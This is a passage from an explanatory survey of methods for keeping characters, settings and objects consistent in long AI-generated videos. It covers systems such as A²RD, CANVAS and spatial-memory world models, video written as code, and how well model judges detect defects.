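VideoMemory sets only the first frame of each shot, and the video model generates the rest from it, which researchers call extrapolation. This lets a scene develop naturally, but anything missing from the first frame may look different than in earlier shots. If Anna's brother walks in halfway through the shot, for example, his face may have changed.

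The alternative is interpolation, in which the software also makes the last frame and the video model fills in the frames between the first and last. The brother's face can then match his reference image by the end of the shot. But an image model has to place everything where it should be several seconds later. If Anna should walk down a street but both pictures show her in nearly the same spot, she will hardly get anywhere.

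*A²RD* (Do, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that chooses between the two for every segment. It combines existing models without extra training. Gemini 3 Flash reads the script and checks the results, Nano Banana 2 makes the pictures, and Veo 3.1 makes the video in eight-second segments.

A²RD extrapolates if the scene stays in one setting and the next scene continues directly from it. Otherwise it interpolates. In one story, a ceramist packs small items in the opening scene, and the next scene takes place in a cobbled alley that already has a reference image. A²RD interpolates so that the segment ends in the right alley. Later he begins to carve and is still carving in the following scene, so A²RD extrapolates. Its choices matched those of human experts more than 85% of the time, and most of its mistakes were unnecessary interpolations.

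If the software finds a fault in an extrapolated segment, it edits the last frame to match the references and generates the segment again with both the first and last frames fixed. In a story about a carpenter, the last frame of one scene lacked his blue scarf, and in the last frame of the next, his face was close to the reference but looked like a slightly different man's. Editing the frames fixed both faults. This method is sensible because the edited frame keeps the positions of the carpenter and the camera from a natural movement, while taking his face and clothes from the reference.

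### What A²RD stores

The memory has three parts:

- *Text records* describe each person, object and place, how they have changed, where they are in relation to one another, and how the camera moves.
- *Images* include the reference pictures and the first and last frame of every finished segment.
- *Video* of the finished segments lets the software check whether a movement continues smoothly from one to the next.

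The text records are useful because a picture doesn't show which of its details must reappear in later scenes. In a story about a marathon runner called Elena, her racing number, 402, drops out of view after about nine scenes and has to return later. The prompt for scene 38 doesn't mention the number, and without the record the image model left it out. With the record, the software added the number to the prompt.

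The software can use the stored video to find a moment that is missing from the saved images. In one story, scene 6 cuts from a red sports car to a dog and then to a steam train, and scene 12 returns to the car. The last frame of scene 6 shows the train, so the software finds the end of the car's shot in the stored video and starts scene 12 from that frame.

For each segment, A²RD repeats four steps:

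1. *Retrieve.* A language model picks out the earlier scenes and reference images that matter for this one.
2. *Generate.* The image model makes any boundary frame that the segment needs, and the video model then makes the segment.
3. *Refine.* A model judge scores several candidates on consistency, physical plausibility, story progress and match to the script. The software edits or regenerates the best one if it still has faults.
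4. *Update.* The software saves the frames, the video and a new text record.

The refinement step applies first to boundary frames, then to video. This order makes sense because an uncorrected mistake in a still image would carry over into the segments on both sides. In one story, a new frame turned a white car in a driveway to face the other way. The frame passed the other checks, but the judge marked it down on a test of spatial logic.

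### A character who leaves and comes back

One of the test stories for A²RD has 40 scenes and lasts a little over five minutes. In scenes 1 to 4, two poor friends, Elias and Sing, lounge on a stained sofa in torn undershirts and odd flip-flops. They are absent from scenes 5 to 14, which take place in a casino. In scene 15 they stand by a pillar in the casino, wearing oversized tuxedos with crooked ties.

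Elias is therefore off screen for 80 seconds and has to return with the same face and different clothes. The script for scene 15 describes his tuxedo but not his face. As designed, A²RD would handle his return roughly like this.

Before any video is made, the language model reads the whole script and lists the characters, objects and places. The image model makes a picture of Elias against a plain white background, from a brief description that leaves room for changes of clothing. The picture of the casino needs far more detail, because furniture and walls mostly stay put. It should include the card table, the grand staircase and the pillar, even though nobody stands by the pillar until scene 15.

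As the software finishes scenes 1 to 4, it saves frames of Elias on the sofa and a text record of his appearance. When it prepares scene 15, it retrieves these along with his reference picture. It also retrieves the casino scenes (5 to 14), which he isn't in. The language model then writes a prompt that combines his face from the sofa scenes, the tuxedo from the script and the room from the casino scenes.

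The last frame of one segment serves as the first frame of the next. Scene 14 begins at the card table and scene 15 turns to different people in another part of the room, so the software would probably generate scene 14 by interpolating between its first and last frames. In that case, the picture of Elias by the pillar has to be ready before the software can make the video for scene 14. Once scene 15 is finished, later scenes can use a new text record that describes him in the tuxedo. By scene 39 he is standing in the rain, so the same tuxedo also has to be soaking wet.

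This story comes from LVBench-C, a benchmark that Do and colleagues built to test such returns. It has about 120 scenarios for videos of three, five and ten minutes, which are divided into 24, 40 and 80 scenes respectively. The main characters, objects or places must be absent for at least ten segments before they reappear, changed or unchanged. In one three-minute story, an empty iron pot goes off screen while a chef peels carrots and lays the table, then returns full of stew. A ten-minute story moves between three parts of a lighthouse during a storm. The lantern room is in a worse state each time it reappears, until its windows are broken and glass covers the floor.

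The minimum absence of 80 seconds is more than ten times the 7.5 seconds in the *RECAP-Forcing* test. For a system with stored references, though, the length of an absence matters less than what happens during it. The system still has its picture of the pot after the chef peels carrots, but it has to infer that the pot should now be full.

A language model wrote the scenarios under rules that forbade random events and required clear causes. People reviewed some of the scenarios. A real screenplay would often leave such changes unstated, so it might be harder to follow.

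### Scores for one, three and five minutes

Do and colleagues compared A²RD with six other methods, including VideoMemory, and ran all of them on the same underlying models. The similarity scores below compare pictures of the same character or place in different scenes.

| Test | A²RD, characters | VideoMemory, characters | A²RD, places | VideoMemory, places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minute, single scene | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
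| Three minutes, 24 scenes | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Five minutes, 40 scenes | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.38 |

A²RD leads throughout, but its character score is far lower at five minutes than at one. The longer tests also use harder stories, which probably account for most of the drop. A typical one-minute prompt describes a woman walking down a Tokyo street, and the software splits this single scene into eight segments. The longer prompts come from LVBench-C, so characters leave, change and return, often in new surroundings. The character scores hardly change between three and five minutes, where the type of story is the same.

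Part of A²RD's lead comes from generating several candidates for each frame and segment and keeping the best. When Do and colleagues gave VideoMemory the same number of attempts on the one-minute test, its average score for characters and places rose from 0.65 to 0.71, closing nearly half the gap to A²RD's 0.78.

The choice of video model seems to matter less than the system around it. A²RD's character scores for one-minute videos were 0.70 and 0.69 with two much smaller open models, compared with 0.74 with Veo. Starting each segment from the last frame of the previous one, without A²RD, scored about 0.50 with the small models and 0.51 with Veo.

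### Why 0.44 and 96.7% can describe the same system

Do and colleagues also used a model judge to look for mistakes in the LVBench-C videos. For characters, places and objects separately, they calculated

consistency = scenes without an obvious unexplained error / all scenes

| Length | Characters | Places | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five minutes, 40 scenes | 96.7% | 91.8% | 95.0% |
| Ten minutes, 80 scenes | 90.5% | 84.0% | 91.5% |

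In a ten-minute video, 9.5% of scenes have an obvious character error (seven or eight out of 80). About 13 scenes have an error in the setting and about seven have one in an object, though some scenes may have more than one kind. An average five-minute video has one or two scenes with a character error, so the ten-minute videos have nearly six times as many.

The ten-minute figures come from only ten stories, which may have been harder. Errors could also spread, because the software retrieves frames from earlier scenes. If a wrong face gets past the judge, it can become a reference for later scenes.

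These percentages and the similarity scores measure different things. The software calculates character similarity by grouping the scenes in which a character should look the same, cropping the character out of the keyframes, and averaging the similarity of every pair of crops. In scene 17 Elias whispers with a pale, twitching face, and in scene 28 he is on the floor with his forehead down. Those two images would look very different even if a real actor played him. Do and colleagues give no score for real films, so it's hard to say how far 0.44 is from the best possible result.

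The judge, by contrast, gives each scene a pass or a fail. It accepts any change that the story explains. Under its instructions, a character fails only for a clear change, such as an obviously different face or body type. The instructions exclude accessories and small differences in clothing, so Elena's missing racing number would probably not count as a character error.

It also covers only the opening frame of each segment. At 24 frames per second, that leaves 191 frames of every eight-second segment unchecked, including any in which a new character might enter. The software has often already checked and corrected the opening frame, so that frame is probably better than the rest. Dividing by all the scenes could inflate the result further if scenes without the character count as consistent.

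The judge agreed with people in about 80% of the cases they checked, so some of its flags may be false alarms. But because it ignores so much, a careful viewer would probably find more faults than these percentages suggest.

### Consistency against story progress

Do and colleagues removed parts of A²RD one at a time on the one-minute test to find out which ones matter. They used another model judge, Gemini 3 Pro, to score narrative coherence, which covers whether events follow sensibly from one another.

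| Version | Narrative coherence | Characters | Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| No memory | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| No text records | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| No stored video | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| No refinement | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| No initial reference images | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Always extrapolate | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Always interpolate | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.85 |

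Always interpolating gave the highest consistency of any version, but narrative coherence fell from 0.90 to 0.71. Consistency rose by only about half a point out of 100 for characters and just over one point for places. When the references and earlier frames determine both ends of every segment, little can change in between, so the woman in the Tokyo street keeps the same face and coat and the street stays the same, but she doesn't walk far.

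The coherence score measures story but also penalises changes in appearance. Consistency went up here, so something else must have lowered the score. The most likely cause is repetition, because the judge's instructions cap the score at 0.6 for a video that repeats actions or settings without a reason in the script.

A faster version of A²RD shows a similar trade-off in longer stories. It makes all the boundary frames first, then interpolates every segment, and skips refining the video. On the five-minute test, it scored higher than the full system for places (0.46 against 0.41) but lower for characters (0.39 against 0.44) and narrative coherence (0.88 against 0.95).

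A²RD's judge also scores story progress. A new frame loses points if it is nearly identical to an earlier one, unless the script calls for a static scene. Without this penalty, the refinement step could raise its consistency scores by copying the previous frame, much as the near-frozen videos in the previous section got high scores for barely moving.

The ablations probably understate the value of reference images. Leaving them out lowered the character score only from 0.74 to 0.71, but the test videos were one-minute single scenes, where the previous segment usually shows the character. A reference image of Elias would matter much more if he returned after ten scenes without him.

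### What viewers noticed

Seven people rated the 40 one-minute videos from each method on a scale from 1 to 5. At least two of them watched each video.

| Quality | A²RD | VideoMemory | Continuing from the last frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 4.89 | 4.40 | 3.95 |
| Objects | 4.67 | 4.05 | 4.05 |
| Places | 4.52 | 3.95 | 3.85 |
| Smooth transitions | 4.34 | 3.10 | 3.63 |
| Narrative coherence | 4.75 | 3.65 | 4.11 |

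The viewers preferred A²RD on every point, which supports the automatic results. They also rated VideoMemory 4.40 for characters, between good and excellent, although its similarity score was only 0.57. A character can evidently look much the same to viewers even when the similarity score is modest.

VideoMemory did worse than simple continuation on transitions and story. It starts a new shot with every segment, which suits a film with many cuts but interrupts a continuous scene, such as a walk down a street. In Zhou and colleagues' own viewer study, five people compared VideoMemory with older methods and preferred it in at least 71% of trials on each measure.

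The panel for A²RD was small, and Do and colleagues don't report how closely its members agreed. The panel rated only the single-scene videos, so no human ratings show whether viewers would accept Elias's return in a tuxedo, or how they would feel about a ten-minute story with 13 faulty settings.

The remaining faults are often small. In one A²RD video, a wooden table suddenly appears when a waiter brings a customer coffee. In another, a room closely resembles the earlier one but isn't the same. A checked shirt reappears in a slightly different colour, the kind of error the judge sometimes misses. Even when the judge detects a fault, two rounds of refinement don't always fix it.

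### Planning the whole story in advance

A²RD makes its reference images in advance but records most changes as it goes. *CANVAS* (Mondal, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that plans changes before making the first picture. For every shot, the plan lists what each character is wearing, where the action takes place, and the state of each object.

Their main example is a museum robbery in five shots. Lena wears a blue dress in shots 1 and 2, a security jacket in shots 3 and 4, and the dress again in shot 5. A golden artefact is in its display case until it is stolen in shot 4, so the case is empty in shot 5. To make the final shot, the software needs a picture of Lena from shot 1 or 2 and the latest state of the display case. A system that always copied the most recent picture would put her in the jacket, while one that copied the gallery from shot 1 would bring back the artefact.

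Planning ahead can also prevent conflicts between shots. In a story about Santa Claus, a later shot needs a fireplace, so CANVAS includes one the first time the room appears. Otherwise the wall would have to change later to fit it in.

Mondal and colleagues report that, on their own continuity measure, CANVAS improved on the best competing method by 21.6% for backgrounds, 9.6% for characters and 7.6% for props. The system makes storyboards, which are sequences of still images, so these results don't account for any errors a video model would add when it animates the images.

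*Co-Director* (2026) focuses more on the overall creative direction. In a chain of agents that runs from script to video, each step can move a little further from the original idea, much as errors build up between chunks. Co-Director picks a creative direction using a multi-armed bandit, an algorithm that tries several options and gradually favours those that score best. It then gives every agent the same direction and refines the results through a feedback loop. Its benchmark has 400 scenarios for 200 invented products, which makes it less likely that a model was trained on real advertisements for them.

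In September 2026, Google Research's *Automating coherent long-form video generation* presented Co-Director, CANVAS and A²RD as parts of one framework. Commercial tools now plan across shots too. Kling's Canvas Agent, one of four systems that *DirectorBench* (2026) compares, lays out the storyboard on a shared canvas before generating any video, so it can account for the other shots when it generates each one.

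## Does building the scene in 3D or in code remove the problem?

Computer-animated films avoid most of these faults because their makers build the scene before drawing any of it. A file holds the shape and colour of every object, and a program draws each frame from that file:

frame at time t = draw(scene at time t, camera at time t)

When a scene is built in 3D or in code, each frame is rendered from the scene file without using earlier frames. An orange tint in frame 100 therefore can't spread to frame 101, and a blue vase stays in the file while the camera looks elsewhere.

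AI systems differ in how much they rely on a stored scene. Some video generators receive 3D information about places they have already shown, but still generate every frame. Marble, a commercial tool, generates a 3D set once, and film-makers stage their shots in it. General-purpose language models such as Claude Opus 5.5 can write a whole animation as code. The more of the picture the stored scene determines, the less of it can drift. But somebody then has to specify details that a video generator fills in automatically, such as how a cheek moves when a character smiles.

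### Finding the earlier view

Interactive world models are video generators that a user steers like a game, with a keyboard or a planned camera path. The software tracks the camera's position, so it can search its memory by place. *AlayaWorld* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with memory organised by time, which may no longer hold a room when the camera returns to it. A search by place also finds the right kitchen when the prompts mention only coffee and a letter.

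Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Matrix-Game 3.0*, describe a fairly simple version. Their system stores earlier frames with the camera's position and direction, but no model of the scene. It compares each planned view with the stored ones:

overlap = volume visible in both views / volume visible in the planned view

The generator receives the frames with the greatest overlap, some recent frames, and the relative positions of the cameras. The system runs at up to 40 frames per second at 720p on nine graphics processors. Searching for the overlapping frames takes a lot of computation, and without a fast approximation of the overlap, the speed drops to 6.6 frames per second.

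This formula ignores walls. Two cameras in neighbouring rooms can have a large overlap without seeing any of the same objects. The system in the full *AlayaWorld* report deals with this by estimating distances:

1. After each chunk, which lasts about a second, a separate network estimates how far every pixel is from the camera. The software stores the frames, the distances and the camera positions.
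2. For the next chunk, it works out which parts of the planned view each stored frame could fill, leaving out surfaces that something else would hide. It picks up to ten frames that together cover as much as possible.
3. It moves their pixels to where they would appear from the new position and merges them into one picture.
4. The generator uses this picture as a guide, with a mask that tells it which areas the camera has never seen.

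The third step is only as accurate as the estimated distances. Suppose a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels moves half a metre sideways. A vase two metres away should shift by 1,000 × 0.5 / 2 = 250 pixels. If the network estimates the distance as 2.2 metres, the vase shifts by only 227 pixels and ends up 23 pixels from the right place.

In August, *AlayaWorld* version 1.1 replaced the separate frames with a single cloud of 3D points, which the software redraws for each chunk. A permanent store can also preserve mistakes, so Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) build the scene in *L3G-World* from Gaussians, small soft-edged blobs of colour, and correct the existing ones as new frames arrive. When they turned off the corrections, all their measures got worse, including how well returning views matched outgoing ones. *Lyra 2.0* (2026) uses its geometry to find relevant old frames and match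 their points to the new view, and has a separate mechanism for drift.

### Does the place look the same on return?

Wang, Liu and colleagues give only pictures as evidence of Matrix-Game's memory. In their revisit test, the second half of the controls reverses the first, and building fronts and textures seem to come back correctly. Choi and colleagues ran a similar test and scored the results. In each 481-frame video (about 20 seconds at 24 frames per second), the camera travels out and retraces its path, and software compares the two views from each position. The scores are in decibels, and higher is better.

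| System | What it stores | Real-world walkthroughs | Home tours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix-Game 3.0 | Earlier frames and camera positions | 12.26 | 17.95 |
| GEN3C | 3D points | 13.54 | 16.62 |
| Lyra 2.0 | 3D points | 13.60 | 17.30 |
| L3G-World | Correctable Gaussians | 16.00 | 18.36 |

Even the best of these matches is loose. A score of 16 decibels means a typical difference of about 40 brightness levels out of 255, and 18.36 means about 31. Some of the difference may come from the camera returning to a slightly different position, which lowers the score even if the room hasn't changed. A high score also doesn't guarantee good images. On the home tours, Matrix-Game had the second-best match of the ten systems tested but the worst image quality on FID, which measures how much generated frames differ from real ones.

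*WorldMemBench* includes a cleaner test of searching by view, because it changes only the memory of one model, LingBot-World-v2. With recent frames alone, the similarity score for faces that returned to view was 0.392. Replacing some of those frames with earlier ones that showed the relevant view raised it to 0.547, slightly above the 0.534 for the complete history. For places, the scores in the same order were 0.610, 0.687 and 0.694. The search added about two seconds to the 260 that each video took, while using the complete history added 62. A small part of the history therefore seems to provide most of the benefit of using all of it.

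AlayaWorld's results are good too, though its tests don't include Matrix-Game 3.0. In the July report, it scored 0.887 for memory on paths that return to an earlier view, compared with 0.848 for HY-World 1.5 and 0.331 for Matrix-Game 2.0. Version 1.1 had the highest average consistency of nine systems on the navigation part of *WBench* (2026), a benchmark for interactive world models, but HY-World 1.5 scored higher on spatial consistency, by 90.6 to 87.9. The one-minute examples have no scores. *DreamX-World 1.0* (2026) warns that a slow camera can raise similarity scores without any real memory.

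A model may show a scene correctly the first time the camera returns to it but not on later returns. *WorldMemBench* has videos of about 20 to 35 seconds, and in some of them the camera turns away and back three times. Averaged over nine models, the similarity of faces fell by 0.217 between the first and third returns, and the similarity of objects fell by 0.229. For places, it fell by 0.152 even when the software confirmed that the camera had left and come back properly. Each return adds newly generated frames, including their errors, to the history, so the models are still partly copying their own earlier output.

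### Rooms that remember but don't change

Some models keep a place consistent by generating very little change in it. *WorldMemBench* also tests whether events continue while the camera is turned away. An AI model scores each event by answering eight questions about it, and the score is zero if the event never starts.

| Model | Faces | Objects | Places | Events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HY-WorldPlay | 0.828 | 0.879 | 0.947 | 0.294 |
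| Matrix-Game 3.0 | 0.483 | 0.612 | 0.782 | 0.046 |
| LingBot-World | 0.393 | 0.448 | 0.728 | 0.808 |

HY-WorldPlay had the best memory for appearance but started only 31.7% of the events. When an event did start, it got about 93% of the questions right (0.294 / 0.317), so its failures come mainly from not starting events rather than from forgetting them. Matrix-Game takes its instructions mainly from a keyboard and mouse, which may explain part of its very low score.

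Stored geometry doesn't help much with tracking how a scene changes. A cloud of points can record where a candle stood, but not how much shorter it should be a few minutes later. If a man crosses the room while the software is collecting points, the cloud may also keep pieces of him in several places. The first *AlayaWorld* paper lists dynamic objects among the limits of spatial memory, and according to the full report, the model captures object states and causes only through their visible results. Version 1.1 came eighth out of nine on WBench's test of cause and effect, though it led in consistency.

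### Filming in a generated set

Marble, made by World Labs, builds a 3D scene out of Gaussians, and a film-maker can then explore and reuse the scene. World Labs' *Framing Worlds* (2025) describes how Tim Simmons used Marble to make *Alarm*, a 48-second film. He moved around a generated space station, chose camera angles and exported still pictures as backgrounds. Another artist, Rik Vasquez, joined four Marble scenes into one set for a series of twelve short episodes.

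All the backgrounds in *Alarm* come from the same geometry and lighting, so a door can't move to another wall between two exported stills. This guarantees more consistency than a reference image does, because the film-maker can get a matching picture from any angle.

The 3D world guarantees a consistent setting only in the still pictures taken from it. Simmons designed his characters in Midjourney, an image generator, and placed them in the stills with other tools. By World Labs' account, Google's Veo 3 then animated these composite pictures, and Simmons tried again when the movement was wrong. If the camera turned during a shot, Veo would presumably have to generate whatever the still didn't show. The characters' faces depended on the image and video models throughout. World Labs reports that the worlds stayed stable, but the company is describing its own product and gives no measurements,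 and the film is less than a minute long.

### Writing the whole video as a program

A video written as code can be made without a generator. DoNews' *Opus5.5真能拍电影，Seedance危险了*, an October 2026 commentary, describes such a video as a function that takes a time and returns a frame. A character's position, a camera move or a fade is a number that changes with time. A window's condition can also be a variable, so once the program sets it to "broken", the window stays broken until another line of code changes it.

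This works only if all the scenes use the same definitions. If a language model writes a separate program for each scene and describes the heroine anew each time, her coat can have five buttons in one scene and six in the next, much as it could with separate video prompts. With code, though, a programmer can fix the fault for good by defining the coat once and reusing that definition in every scene.

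Users began posting videos made with code as soon as Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. 量子位's *Opus 5.5代码直出视频刷屏！审美暴打GPT* (2026) collects several, including a grainy 78-second animation that took 45 minutes to make, a 30-second paper-cut film with about ten shots, and a 3D model of a skeletal dragon. These examples show that the model can produce varied and attractive animation, but they may not be typical because people tend to post their successes.

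*30 Creators Tested What Claude Opus 5.5 Can Do* (Karo, MacLellan and colleagues, 2026) reports a less selective test. Writers asked the model for a video with the same short prompt, changing only the name and address of their publication. The 21 who rated their satisfaction gave a median score of 6 out of 10, with a range of 0 to 10. Karo concluded that one vague prompt often gives a decent first draft but rarely a finished video. One writer revised hers and raised her score from 5 to 7.5. The scores measure satisfaction rather than consistency, and the conditions weren't equal because some participants had saved instructions and brand material that the model could use.

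The most film-like example combines code with generated images. According to DoNews, a user called anabology spent five minutes writing a prompt, supplied a mood board (a set of pictures that fix the style), and gave Opus access to Midjourney. Twelve hours later he had a short dystopian film with consistent characters. Opus planned the shots, wrote the image prompts, and handled the movement and editing in code, but Midjourney drew the key pictures. The characters' consistency from one picture to another depended on Midjourney and the mood board, not on the code, so the film is better evidence for careful use of references than for drawing people with code.

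The evidence for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is thinner. 胡静婕 (2026), in *AI视频生成没有「终局」*, writes that it can operate Blender, a 3D modelling program, and the game engine Unreal, which would let it build complete scenes. The article gives no example of a film made this way. Its one detailed case is a YouTube video that Astra made from a single open-ended instruction. Astra did the research, script and editing, and used a cloned voice and a digital presenter. A presenter talking to the camera is an easy test of whether places and characters stay the same.

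### Realistic people, and the animator's reply

A stored face keeps the same bone structure in every frame, which solves the identity problem. But an actor also has to wince, hesitate and talk with his mouth full, and the program needs instructions for each of these movements and for how the skin, hair and clothes move with them. If those instructions are wrong, the character looks like the right man but moves like a puppet. None of these examples shows a human performance made in code that could pass for live action, and both *Alarm* and the dystopian film relied on image generators for their people.

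One compromise is to animate a simple 3D figure and have a video model repaint it as a realistic actor. The 3D animation sets where everything is, but the model still generates the skin and cloth, so their appearance can drift. The half-hour guided videos discussed earlier had this problem, even though existing footage controlled the layout of every frame. The model may also change details that were correct in the 3D scene, such as the number of buttons on a coat.

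One reply is that much animation, such as cartoons and animated charts, doesn't need realistic skin or acting. 胡静婕 argues that code suits motion graphics, explainers and small games because users can change a shot by editing a few lines, without generating it again and hoping for a better result. The article mentions a company promotional video that cost only $2, and a collection of more than 400 works made with Opus 5.5. Businesses often change the wording, colours and figures in such videos, so cheap, exact edits may matter more to them than realism.

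This reply is convincing for material that people would have drawn or animated anyway. The lukewarm scores in Karo's test weaken it only slightly, since a dull layout is a different problem from a changing face, and a user can revise the layout. The pure-code films that 量子位 describes are short, but a longer film shouldn't make a character less consistent if every scene uses the same definition. In a ten-minute explainer, changing the fox's scarf from red to green could take one edit, and the program would draw the green scarf wherever it appears in the 14,400 frames.

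## How well can other models check a long video, and what does it cost?

Every method described so far leaves some errors in the finished video, and finding them by eye is slow. Many systems give part of this work to a model judge, a multimodal language model that scores a video or looks for faults in it. Using a judge to choose between several attempts can improve a video, but judges still miss most of the defects that careful human viewers mark. Judging is fairly cheap, and most of the money goes on generating the extra attempts.

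### How a judge checks a shot

To check a new shot, the software samples some of its frames and looks for reference images and earlier scenes that show the same people or place. It gives all of these to the judge, along with the script. The judge lists the differences and identifies which ones the story explains. If the story doesn't explain a difference, such as a sixth button on a coat that had five, the software edits a picture or generates the shot again.

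A²RD, the Google system that builds a video in eight-second segments, has two separate judges. One gives finished scenes a pass or a fail, and produced the consistency percentages for five- and ten-minute videos. The other works while the software is making the video and gives scores from 1 to 10. Do and colleagues give it eight criteria for still frames and ten for video:

| What the judge examines | What it scores |
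|---|---|
| A new frame, next to reference images and earlier frames | Characters and objects, place, story progress, spatial layout |
| A written description of that frame, next to the records of earlier scenes | State of the characters and objects, state of the place |
| The frame and its prompt | Match to the prompt, physical plausibility |
| A video segment and the one it continues | Characters and objects, place, movement, camera |
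| A written description of the segment's start, next to a list of later changes | Characters and objects, place |
| The segment and the script | Match to the script, physical plausibility, story progress, fit with the planned last frame |

The judge in the fifth row is instructed not to watch the video. It compares two texts that a model wrote after watching it. This makes it harder to miss a detail in the text, such as a racing number, but if both texts just say "brown jacket", the judge can't detect that the lapels have changed shape. Characters scored 9.9 out of 10 on this check before any repairs, so it seldom finds a problem. Either characters rarely change within eight seconds, or the descriptions are too coarse to show the changes.

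### Edit or start again

When a frame scores badly, the language model chooses between editing it and generating a new picture. An edit suits a small fault, such as tools missing from a table. Each edit addresses only one fault, because image models have trouble fixing several at once. A wrong camera angle or room layout requires a new picture from a rewritten prompt.

The software records earlier rewrites to guide the next one. It marks a rewrite as a success if every score rose and a failure if every score fell, then draws lessons from both. In one case, the prompt for a baker wiping his workbench specified the "established" camera angle, which gives an image model little information. The rewritten prompt described the view directly and gave the positions of the mixing bowl, jar and oven, and the average score rose from 6.4 to 8.3.

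A²RD makes three candidates in each of two rounds, so a segment needs at most six pictures and six videos. It stops early if the average score reaches 9. These are the judge's average scores across all the benchmarks:

| Score | Before repair | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames, all criteria | 8.74 | 9.26 | 9.41 |
| Frames, spatial layout | 7.08 | 8.38 | 8.71 |
| Video, all criteria | 7.93 | 8.19 | 8.49 |
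| Video, place matches the previous segment | 7.43 | 8.11 | 8.80 |
| Video, characters and objects match the previous segment | 7.25 | 7.53 | 7.73 |

The video average is still below 9 after two rounds, so many segments probably use all six attempts.

Some of the improvement may not be real, because the software keeps the candidate with the highest score and the table reports that same score. If six candidates were equally good and the judge's scores varied at random, the highest score would still be about 1.3 standard deviations above the average. But at least part of the gain is real, since viewers also preferred A²RD's videos and its results got worse without the repair step.

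### Questions instead of a fixed list

A fixed list of criteria can overlook a fault that is peculiar to one clip. Song, Pfister and Song (2026), in *VQQA*, describe a system that writes new questions for every video:

1. A model watches the clip, reads the prompt and looks at any reference images. It writes questions about how well the clip matches them and about its visual quality.
2. A model answers each question with a score from 0 to 100.
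3. The software rewrites the prompt to deal with the low-scoring answers and generates a new clip.
4. A separate rating compares every clip so far with the user's original prompt. The process ends when a clip scores 100 or the best score stops improving, and the software keeps the clip with the highest rating.

For a test prompt about three fish swimming in the sea, the questions might cover whether there are always three fish and whether any two merge. The overall rating in step 4 matters because a series of small corrections can lead away from what the user wanted. When Song and colleagues kept the last clip instead of the best one, the average score fell by about a point.

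VQQA raised the average score on T2V-CompBench, which measures whether a clip combines the right objects, actions and attributes, from 41.9 to 53.5 with the open model CogVideoX-5B and from 55.9 to 61.8 with Google's Veo 3.1. Generating five clips from the original prompt and using an automatic scorer to pick the best raised the scores to 48.7 and 59.5, matching about 60% of VQQA's improvement in both cases.

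These tests used short clips. Google Research also includes VQQA in its framework for long video, where the questions would have to take into account what has already happened in the story. For example, "Is the window still broken?" is a useful question only if there is a record of the window breaking. Song and colleagues don't test this.

### How many defects do judges find?

A model's measured success at finding flaws depends greatly on who lists them. Song and colleagues report that VQQA found 82% of the listed flaws, compared with 70% when they simply asked the same model to find flaws. But GPT-5.2 had compiled the list from another model's written assessments of the videos, and a Gemini model graded the results. The 82% therefore measures how well one model finds flaws that another model described, and those may be easier to see.

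VQQA wrote a suitable question for 97% of the listed flaws, and the answer revealed the flaw in about 85% of those cases, so most of the misses came from the answers. The reported precision of over 99% measures whether the questions were relevant to the clip, not how often VQQA reports a fault that isn't there.

Models do much worse when they are tested against defects marked by people. In *Verus-Insight*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) had annotators go through generated videos frame by frame and note each visible defect and when and where it appeared. They then gave models these videos, mixed with real ones, and compared the models' findings with the annotators' notes.

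| Model | Marked defects found | Findings that match a marked defect | Real or generated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 32% | 18% | 89% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 30% | 26% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26% | 14% | 51% |
| Verus-Insight | 15% | 17% | 89% |

The last column averages the accuracy for real and generated videos, so guessing would score 50%. GPT-5.5 did well on this measure but missed two-thirds of the marked defects, and more than four-fifths of the defects it reported did not match any marked one. A model can evidently recognise the general look of generated video without being able to identify what is wrong with it.

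Some of the unmatched findings may be real faults, because the annotators marked only the faults that stood out. The annotators also searched frame by frame, so an ordinary viewer would probably miss some of the faults that the models missed.

Zhang and colleagues trained a small model, Verus-Insight, for this task. It did better on a second collection of videos, where it found 37% of the marked defects and 34% of its findings were correct. Gemini 3.6 Flash found 55% of the marked defects in that collection, but only 17% of its findings were correct. Verus-Insight's training data included part of the collection, which may have helped it.

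*Artifact-Bench* (Tang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models and four human experts on the same three tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest overall score of the models.

| Task | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Human experts | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether a video is real or generated | 74.0% | 93.6% | 50% |
| Choose the more realistic of two generated videos | 48.6% | 86.4% | 50% |
| Pick out every kind of defect present, from six options | 9.8% | 80.3% | about 2% |

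In the third task, one missing or extra option makes the whole answer wrong, but the human experts still answered correctly four times out of five. Larger models and models that reason before answering generally did no better than other models, which suggests that the hard part is seeing the defect.

Judges seem more useful for checking whether two pictures show the same coat than for deciding which of two videos looks more real. In the second task, the model had to judge realism, which is vague, and it had no reference to compare against. Its result there looks the most worrying for a system like A²RD, which depends on a judge to choose between candidates. But when Do and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro choose between several attempts by older systems, with reference images for the still frames, characters and places became more consistent.

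Neither benchmark includes newer models such as GPT-6 Astra, so the best current models may do better. The benchmarks also don't test whether a model can detect that a character's face has changed between minute one and minute nine.

### What 80% agreement means

Do and colleagues checked some of the verdicts from A²RD's pass-or-fail judge by hand and agreed with 80% of them. They don't report how many they checked. The figure also doesn't cover the judge that scores candidates during production, which has different instructions.

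They say the result shows that the judge's flags work for obvious errors. If the 80% refers to flags, about one flag in five is a false alarm. In the ten-minute videos, the judge flagged a character error in seven or eight of the 80 scenes, so about six of those errors would be real. The figure doesn't measure errors in the scenes that passed.

If the agreement figure covers passes as well as flags, it is even weaker evidence. When a tenth of scenes contain an error, a judge that passes every scene agrees with people 90% of the time but catches no errors. To measure how many errors a judge catches, someone must first mark every error in a set of complete videos.

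The judge is also designed to flag only clear changes. This avoids many false alarms, but it misses continuity mistakes that a film's audience might notice, such as a shirt that comes back in a slightly different colour.

### Faults between the sampled frames

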